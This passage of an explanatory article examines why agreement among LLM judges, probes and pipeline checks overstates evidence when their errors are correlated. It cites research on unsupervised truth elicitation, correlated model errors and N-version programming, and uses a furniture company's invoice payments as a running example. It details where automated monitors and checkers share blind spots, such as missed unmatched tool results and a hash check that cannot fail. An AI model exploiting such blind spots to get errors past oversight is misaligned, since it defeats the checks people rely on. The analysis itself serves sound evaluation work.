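But plausible results don't prove that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose all three judges get their answers from the supplier file, and they misread it independently on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of items. They would agree at the same rates as before, 74, 66 and 62 per cent, and the formula would again give accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Those figures would correctly measure how often the judges report the file accurately. But if the file is wrong on a fifth of the items, and the misreadings are unrelated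 to the file's errors, the judges' answers are true only 74, 68 and 62 per cent of the time. The formula overestimates how often they are true because the judges' errors are independent given the file's contents, but not given the truth.

Measuring independence directly requires the true label of every item, which the company lacks. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), the error correlation of two classifiers, on items with the same right answer, equals the share of items that both get right minus the product of their separate accuracies. Two classifiers that are each right 60 per cent of the time and always fail together have a correlation of 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. Classifiers built from separate data and separate features had correlations of around 0.01, so near-independence is achievable, but language models may share errors even when they come from different firms.

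### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels that mark which statements are true.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for each statement, then subtracts the average for all statements with the same answer, so that the last word doesn't dominate the comparison. A small function called a probe then converts each set of activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the statement is true.

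The training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible across all the questions:

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features in a model are likely to share it.

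Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent when the researchers asked the models directly and corrected for a bias towards one answer. A probe given the true labels scored 83.7 per cent. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers scored CCS both ways and kept the higher figure. They also outlined a way to choose the side without labels.

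A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. The proof takes only a few lines. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. Then:

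- The first term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0.
- The second term is [min{*h*, 1 − *h*}]² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.
- The loss can't be negative, so zero is the best possible value.
- The probe's final answer is the average of *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), which is *h*.

So a probe that reports whether the number of letters is even does as well on this test as one that reports the truth.

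A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be made to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both of its probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. This leaves its loss unchanged, as long as the second term of the loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original formula didn't do.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to calculate the number of letters from the activations. The probe that training finds depends on which features are easiest to pick up. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. CCS and two simpler methods had identified the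 tone of the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but all three fell to 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, when the words were added. The simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was either positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods then mostly matched Alice's stated opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, but in either case the probes were no longer tracking the review. A model with extra training in following instructions was more resistant, but it showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

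Adding more consistency rules might exclude irrelevant features, such as the presence of the word "banana", but it would probably not exclude a person's opinions. Those opinions can be as logically consistent as the truth, and representing what different people believe helps a model predict text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that an obvious feature such as an added word has less influence. This may remove some distractions, but the next most prominent feature still might not be truth.

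### When consistent labels match the truth

A more recent method has done much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

*U* = *α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides each label in turn, calculates the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. An inconsistency might be two different answers to the same sum, both labeled "true". The constant *α* sets the balance between mutual predictability and consistency.

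The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, assigns it the label to which the model gives the highest probability based on the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

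Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on external labels. The table gives the results as percentages, along with those for CCS where they tested it.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
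| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

ICM beat the outside labels on the third task, where they came from single human annotators, and nearly matched them on the others, where they were the true labels. The results surprised the researchers so much that they repeated the experiment after removing the true labels from the files, in case the labels had leaked into the training. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

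This is strong evidence that coherence can lead to the truth on some tasks. Coherence works when the model already has a concept that matches the one the researchers want, and that concept organises the examples better than any other. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can recognise correct solutions fairly well, so each correct label helps it predict the others.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the model was told only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had a different standard for a good poem, and checking that its labels were coherent could not reveal this reader's preference.

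Bank account ownership is more like the sun poems than the maths problems, because nothing in a model's general knowledge makes account 55208814 more likely to belong to the fabric supplier than to a thief who has copied the supplier's paperwork.

The researchers had reference labels for all five tasks, so they could tell that ICM had succeeded on the first four and failed on the poems. A company that uses such a method without labels would have to judge which kind of task it faces. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how badly such methods can fail. They tested CCS, other probes, a method that trains a probe on easy questions with known answers and applies it to harder ones, and a method related to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples.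 They did not test ICM itself.

The first challenge was a distracting feature. When the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompts asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

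The second challenge was a lopsided training set. Each method had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and the researchers measured how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, as they might be in a real company, only the method trained on easy questions with known answers scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a large model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Lopsided data didn't always hurt CCS, which did about as well or better on maths problems when every training example was wrong.

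The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factually right answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but all of them were almost as confident about the opinions as about the maths. No method that worked without labels for the task itself reached 60 per cent on a measure where 50 per cent means equal confidence in both.

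Combining several methods sometimes helped but didn't solve any of the three problems. The tests used Llama 3.1, which is well behind current models, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. Canavan and colleagues' main warning, which doesn't depend on those percentages, is that people most want these methods where they have no true labels, and there a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

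### Newspapers, novels and fuel gauges

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the same problem in human knowledge. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he discusses someone who checks his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein argues that the picture cannot confirm the memory if the person has no way to test whether the picture is correct. It would be like buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

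A second copy of the same newspaper would expose a smudge or a printing fault in the first, and repeated extraction catches slips in the same way. But every copy carries the same reporter's mistake. A different newspaper with its own reporters would be real evidence, and its strength would depend on how independently the two papers' reporters had worked.

The larger dispute concerns coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. According to the isolation objection, a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have no connection with the world. For example, someone who believed every word of a carefully plotted novel would have a coherent but largely false picture of events.

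Laurence BonJour gave the best-known coherentist reply in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He required a system of beliefs to keep taking in observations, meaning beliefs that occur to people when they look and listen, without inference. Someone who believed the novel would soon observe streets and people that didn't match it. BonJour argued that if a system stays coherent for a long time while new observations keep arriving, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

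This is a good reply, but it relies on observations that could have contradicted the system, so it supports the view that coherence needs something from outside the system. Critics added that a person can tell which beliefs came from observation only by relying on further beliefs. The furniture company has a similar problem. A row in the supplier file might be marked "confirmed by telephone", but that is another record, and a careless clerk could have entered it without calling anyone.

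Donald Davidson replied differently in a 1983 paper, arguing that most of anyone's beliefs must be true because we can understand what people mean only by connecting their words with the things that usually cause them to speak. Even if he was right, a company whose records are mostly true can still be wrong about one bank account.

A later puzzle concerns using a source to confirm its own reliability. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without ever having checked it. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and that conclusion, she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times and finding the gauge right every time, she decides that it is reliable.

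Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, the theory seems to allow that Roxanne knows the tank is full each time, and can therefore come to know that the gauge is reliable without ever testing it. Stewart Cohen raised the same problem in 2002 for any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Philosophers disagree about which step to reject, but few think Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge, since one stuck on "full" would also have given her a perfect record.

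A pipeline can do the same thing without anyone noticing. Suppose the furniture company lets an agent update the supplier file from incoming invoices, then measures the agent's accuracy by comparing the accounts it extracts with that same file. The match rate could be close to 100 per cent no matter how many of the accounts belong to thieves. Roxanne could test her gauge by pouring a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank and seeing where the needle stops.

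## Measuring how much evidence agreement gives

The likelihood ratio, the last factor in Bayes' rule, measures how much evidence agreement gives. It is the chance of agreement if the claim is true, divided by the chance of agreement if the claim is false.

### Agreeing witnesses

Suppose the furniture company has no delivery note for 40 rolls of fabric and asks the warehouse workers whether the lorry came. Each worker is three times as likely to say yes if it came as if it didn't. If the odds that it came start even, one yes makes them 3 to 1, a second 9 to 1 and a third 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96 per cent.

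This multiplication depends on how the workers arrive at their answers. If *A* is the claim, ¬*A* is its negation, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the first two reports, then

P(*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) / P(¬*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = [P(*A*) / P(¬*A*)] × [P(*E*₁ | *A*) / P(*E*₁ | ¬*A*)] × [P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, ¬*A*)]

The last factor is what the second report adds to the first. If the reports are independent given the truth, it is 3. If the second worker always repeats the first, she would say yes whether or not the lorry came, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Most real panels fall between these two cases.

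Philosophers have argued about whether agreement can count as evidence when the witnesses have no credibility individually. In 1946 C. I. Lewis pointed out that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, because they could have told so many different false ones. But he thought each report needed some credibility of its own. BonJour, a coherentist, replied in 1985 that agreement was enough if the reports were independent.

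Lewis was right, on the standard definitions of independence and lack of credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the proof, which Michael Huemer first published in 1997 and Erik Olsson generalised in 2002. If a single report leaves the probability of *A* unchanged, the report must be equally likely whether *A* is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so the combined ratio is also 1, and agreement among the reports leaves the probability of *A* unchanged. Huemer has since proposed different definitions under which agreement could help, but they are much less widely used.

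Lewis's remark about the number of false stories also applies to extraction. Two clerks who misread an eight-digit account number at random would almost never write down the same wrong number. Agreement on an exact value is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no, unless something such as a forged invoice leads both clerks to the same wrong value.

Records can also fit together without being identical, as an invoice, an order and a delivery note do. Philosophers have proposed several measures of this fit, or coherence. One divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the reports are independent and individually credible. Olsson proved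 the same result in a different way in 2005.

Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims where one set is more likely to be true when the sources' reliability is low, and the other when it is high. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true at some level of reliability. Coherence is still a useful guide, since Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that for most measures, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. But nobody can turn a coherence score into a probability without knowing how reliable the sources are.

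### The floor that a shared source sets

Suppose the company is about to make 10,000 payments and 200 of them are wrong. In 60 of the 200, the supplier file is wrong. The other 140 have errors that a comparison with the file could expose. A check against the file catches 95 per cent of the 140, or 133. It misses the other 7 and all 60 payments with a wrong file entry, which leaves 67 wrong payments.

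Each additional check against the same file independently catches 95 per cent of the 140. Someone who knew only that the first check let through 67 of 200 errors, or 33.5 per cent, might expect each new check to let through 33.5 per cent of the remaining errors. The table compares that expectation with the actual result.

| Checks against the file | Wrong payments expected if all errors were independent | Wrong payments actually left |
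|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 22 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 60.0 |

After *k* checks, an average of 60 + 140 × 0.05^*k* wrong payments remain. The second term quickly approaches zero, but the 60 remain however many checks the company adds.

The floor also limits how much evidence agreement can give. Before any checks, the odds that a payment is correct are 9,800 to 200, or 49 to 1. If the checks pass every correct payment, the odds after one check are about 146 to 1, and no number of further checks can raise them above 163 to 1. In general, if a share *s* of the wrong outputs comes from a source that every check relies on, passing all the checks can multiply the odds by at most 1/*s*. Here *s* is 60/200, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most about 3.33.

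After the first check, further comparisons with the file can remove at most 7 more wrong payments. Calling each supplier would remove 30, even if the calls exposed only half of the wrong entries in the file.

### Counting effective votes

Judges that share some errors but not all of them are harder to assess. "Judge" here means any model or person who gives a verdict on a case. The usual measure of shared errors is the phi coefficient, φ, which is the correlation between two judges' mistakes. If the judges err at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, then

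φ = (share of cases both get wrong − *e*₁*e*₂) / √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

The phi coefficient (φ) measures the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. For example, if two judges each get 30 per cent of cases wrong and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 9 per cent. If both are wrong on 17 per cent, φ is about 0.38.

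The effective number of votes turns this correlation into a number of judges. The method comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble each other. Suppose *k* judges have errors with the same variance *v*, and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average error is *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*. For *n* independent judges it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

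*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. For any φ above 0, adding judges cannot raise *n* above 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 votes.

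The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated independent voting by judges with the same error patterns, allowing for some items being harder than others. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items. They were right on 90.9 per cent of those, compared with 63.1 per cent of the items where they disagreed, so unanimity was evidence that an answer was correct. But the judges were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02 per cent.

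Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, where the majority view is a weak standard of truth. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on a different test, in which judges chose the better of two chatbot answers and the right choice was fixed in advance.

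Changing the prompt or making the models' word choice more random had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, scored 70.7 per cent on the sentence pairs, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs did exactly that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603.

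Newer and more accurate models can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) first tested a panel of ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, and found it was worth about 3.5 independent votes. They then tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each judged 400 pairs of chatbot answers with 91 to 93 per cent accuracy. These three erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Their average correlation was 0.56, so they were worth only 1.41 independent votes.

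A panel worth fewer votes can still be more accurate. The majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while that of five small models, worth 2.77 votes, was right 70.5 per cent of the time. The effective number of votes measures how much a panel's members duplicate each other, so a designer also needs to know how accurate they are. A mixture of six leading models and the five small ones was worth 3.83 votes, but its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models.

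Correlation also affects comparisons between systems. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 cases, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such samples of 100 cases from one group of questions. In 28 per cent of the samples, the difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each case once.

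### The same wrong answer

Lewis's argument assumed that mistaken witnesses would tell different stories, but language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for whether the same company had made both.

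Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model is right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, so the odds that either model's answer is right are 4 to 1. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both give the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so the odds that a shared answer is right are 48 to 1. If the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.4 and they choose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, both are right 70.4 per cent of the time and both give the same wrong answer 6.2 per cent of the time. The odds that a shared answer is right then fall to about 11 to 1, which is still better than the 4 to 1 for one model alone.

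A company might also ask one model the same question in several ways and trust the answers that don't change. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 800 questions from professional finance exams and a set of calculations on company accounts, and varied the questions in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, reordering the options, translating or adding irrelevant text. For each kind of variation, the model answered the original question and three variants, and received a consistency score from 0 to 1.

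This gave 23,170 observations. The table divides them at a score of 0.8, which the researchers call the standard threshold for such filters.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Low consistency was a good warning sign, as answers with low consistency had 8.2 times the odds of being wrong. Keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. But nearly 90 per cent of answers were consistent, so they still included 60 per cent of all the errors. In 78 per cent of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Raising the threshold to a perfect score removed few of the consistent errors.

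In the same table, about 93 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong answers were consistent. Consistency therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5 (the likelihood ratio), while inconsistency divided them by 5.3. In this test, disagreement was much stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than agreement was that it was right.

Using both models wouldn't have removed these errors. The two models were tested on 4,264 of the same combinations of question and variation. If their errors were independent, both would have been consistently wrong on about 45 of these, but both were consistently wrong on 159, or 3.54 times as many. Hard questions that most models get wrong probably account for some of the excess, since the calculation doesn't adjust for difficulty. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on the two models' agreement would accept the same wrong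 answers. The exact rates may not carry over to other subjects, and many of the observations are variations on the same 800 questions.

If judges from different companies can be this similar, a designer needs another way to choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' raw responses to open-ended prompts. A compression program shrinks two similar texts more when it compresses them together than separately, and the difference measures how much structure they share beyond using the same characters. Pairs of models with less shared structure tended to fail together less often on ten other benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The measure could help a designer shortlist judges, but it can't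 show that those judges are independent.

### Separate authors and shared mistakes

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the cost of writing every version was a major obstacle, but people are trying the idea again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

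The method's reliability depends on how often separate versions fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the mid-1980s with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

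Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two of the tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from the problem's geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer remembered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for these mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently get the same parts wrong.

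Knight and Leveson's experiment covered only one small program, and they said that using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than the independence calculation suggested. Even so, supporters of the method criticised the study. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

Testing whether programs fail independently becomes harder as the programs improve, because there are fewer failures to compare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

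The same thing can happen with the checks in an agent pipeline. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied software that prepares records of agents' work for a language model to judge. Two checkers, whose writers worked separately but from the same written plan, tested whether those records met ten requirements. The researchers then planted 34 faults that both checkers could have seen. One checker missed two faults, and the other missed one of the same two.

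The fault both checkers missed was a tool result with no matching call. In the furniture company's log, this might be a confirmation from the payment tool with no instruction to pay. The plan required calls and results to match one to one. Both checkers tested whether every call had a result, but neither tested whether every result had a call.

One shared miss is little evidence by itself. If the second checker's only miss had been random, it would have matched one of the first checker's two misses about 6 per cent of the time. But the shared miss resembles the straight-line mistake, because both writers handled the obvious half of a requirement and forgot the other half.

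Xia and colleagues also found a check that could never fail. One checker was meant to verify hashes, short codes that are calculated from a text and change if the text does. It loaded the text, hashed it twice and compared the results. These would match whether or not anyone had altered the file, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

### What trusted references change

A panel can also read something other than the claim. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how this affects shared errors. Zhou and Lin took 600 true claims from a fact-checking dataset and made a false version of each, changing a number in 300 and a name in the other 300. Three small models judged the claims without any source. One true claim was that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 211 games. All three models accepted the false version, which changed the number to 169.

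Zhou and Lin use two statistics. The first is the average correlation between the judges' false accepts, which they calculate from false claims only. It differs from Kohli's φ because it leaves out mistaken rejections, which cause delay but don't let errors through. The second, the false-consensus lift, is

*L* = (share of false claims that every judge accepts) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

where each *p* is the share of false claims that one judge accepts. A lift of 3 means that unanimous mistakes are three times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently.

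Zhou and Lin calculated the lift only for false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had rejected, to avoid counting claims that were too obscure.

| What changed in the claim | Correlation of false accepts | False claims all three accepted | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.402 | 15.9% | 3.1 |
| Name | 0.368 | 3.1% | 18.1 |

The changed numbers are a bigger problem than the changed names because the judges unanimously accepted about five times as large a share of them, even though the names have a much higher lift. When each judge seldom errs, a handful of cases can produce a high lift, so lift is useful only alongside the rate of unanimous acceptance.

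The same three judges then saw each claim again with a trusted reference, and they no longer unanimously accepted any of the false claims. This test was easy because each false claim differed from its reference by one number or name. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims and the abstracts of published papers. The judges unanimously accepted ten of these claims without the abstracts and none with them, although the correlation between individual judges' false accepts fell only from 0.312 to 0.108.

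The quality of the reference also mattered. When a simple search program chose the sentences the judges saw, the majority still accepted only about 2 per cent of false scientific claims, compared with 21 per cent without any reference. But it also accepted only 30 to 33 per cent of true claims, compared with 60 per cent before.

In one control, the references made the judges miss more errors. Zhou and Lin made 300 self-contradictory claims, which a reader could reject without outside information. The panel's majority accepted about 4 of these without references and 42 with them. A difference in the instructions may help explain the increase. When the judges had a reference, they had to decide whether the claim was consistent with it rather than whether the claim was factually correct, and this can draw attention away from the claim's internal logic.

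The panel without references was also strict with true claims, accepting only about 55 per cent of them, whereas it accepted all of them with references. A company could avoid the extra errors by using the reference only to overturn approvals, so that a claim must be approved both with and without it. In this control, that would have kept false accepts low but left the many mistaken rejections in place.

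### Measuring dependence on a labelled sample

Estimating dependence takes a labelled sample, a set of cases whose right answers someone has established from ground truth. A company can then:

1. run every judge on every case, without showing it the other judges' verdicts
2. count how many of the wrong cases each judge accepts
3. count how many each pair accepts together, and calculate φ for each pair
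4. average the φ values and calculate the effective number of votes
5. compare the share of wrong cases that every judge accepts with the share that independence predicts

Suppose the furniture company's sample contains 100 wrong invoices. Three reviewing models accept 20, 25 and 30 of them. The first and second accept 14 of the same invoices, the first and third 15, and the second and third 17. All three accept the same 12.

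For the first pair, φ is (0.14 − 0.20 × 0.25) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 0.52. For the other two pairs it is 0.49 and 0.48, so the average is about 0.50. The three reviewers are therefore worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.50), or 1.5 independent votes. If they were independent, all three would accept 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 of the wrong invoices, or 1.5 out of 100. All three actually accept 12 out of 100, so the lift is 12 / 1.5, or 8.

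If one objection is enough to stop an invoice, the panel catches 88 of the 100, while the best reviewer alone catches 80. The company can compare those eight extra catches with the cost of two more reviewers and the false alarms they raise. If 2 per cent of its 10,000 monthly invoices are wrong, about 24 wrong ones will get past the panel each month, compared with the 3 expected from the independence calculation.

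The count of unanimous mistakes matters as much as the average φ, because an average over all pairs can hide a few judges who fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

The sample must contain enough errors to compare. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items, but the judges in that study were wrong on roughly a third of them. If 2 per cent of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 200 will include about four wrong ones, so the company needs a larger sample or one that deliberately includes more wrong invoices.

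The estimate also goes out of date when the kind of error changes. Zhou and Lin calibrated a rule on the self-contradictory claims, which the panel usually rejected, and the rule correctly found no sign of dangerous agreement. When claims with changed numbers replaced the self-contradictory ones, the panel accepted 43 per cent of the false claims, and only a new labelled sample revealed the problem. The rule detected it in 8 of 10 trials when the new sample had 25 false claims, and in all 10 when it had 50.

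The labels need to come from a source other than the records that the judges read. For example, two of the checks against the supplier file each miss 67 of the 200 wrong payments. If the labels come from telephone calls that establish who owns each account, the company will find that both checks miss about 60 of the same payments, and φ is 0.85. If the labels come from the supplier file instead, the company will count the 60 payments with wrong file entries as correct. Among the 140 errors that remain, the two checks' misses are independent, so φ is zero. The company would then wrongly conclude that the checks are independent, although they work as a single check on the errors that matter most.

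## Following a wrong input through the pipeline

A labelled sample shows how the checks handle errors that have already happened. A company can learn how they would handle other errors by planting one in a test copy of the pipeline and following it to the payment. The company knows the right answer because it made the error itself, and it can test the checks against frauds too rare to turn up in a sample.

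### Planting an error

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Copy the pipeline and its records, and replace the payment tool with one that only logs each payment.
2. Pick an invoice that the pipeline handles correctly and whose details someone has confirmed.
3. Choose where the error will enter and change one value there, in every place it appears.
4. Run the original and the changed version with the same models, prompts and settings.
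5. For each check, write down whether it read the false value, what it compared the value with, whether that reference was also false, and whether the invoice passed.
6. Note the final action, including what staff do with an invoice that a check has stopped.
7. List every record that now contains the false value.

One pair of runs isn't enough, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and even a harmless edit can change what it does next. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, dealt with this by adding a control. They studied agents that keep notes on long conversations and later answer questions from them. In one run they planted an error in the notes, and in another they only reordered the sentences. They then calculated

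excess failure rate = (right answers after reordering − right answers after the error) / (questions answered correctly before any edit)

The planted errors were followed by 267 wrong answers. When the researchers corrected only the planted error, 209 of these answers became right. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the reordering, and 3 stayed wrong. Without these extra runs, the researchers would have attributed all 267 wrong answers to the planted errors, about 28 per cent more than the 209 they could trace to them.

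For an invoice, a suitable control is to move the supplier's address or reorder the line items without changing any facts.

### One false account at three points of entry

Suppose the furniture company runs this test on the timber invoice. The timber merchant's real account is 61027734, and the test replaces it with 48815209, which also has eight digits. The payment tool pays whichever account is in the extraction.

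The false account can enter through the extraction, the invoice or the supplier file. The table adds a fourth case, where the false account is in both the supplier file and the invoice, because that happened with the fabric invoice. It omits the arithmetic check and the comparison with the purchase order because neither reads the account. "Alarm" assumes that any model involved works correctly.

| Check | False in the extraction | False on the invoice | False in the supplier file | False in the file and on the invoice |
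|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Pass | Pass | Doesn't read it | Pass |
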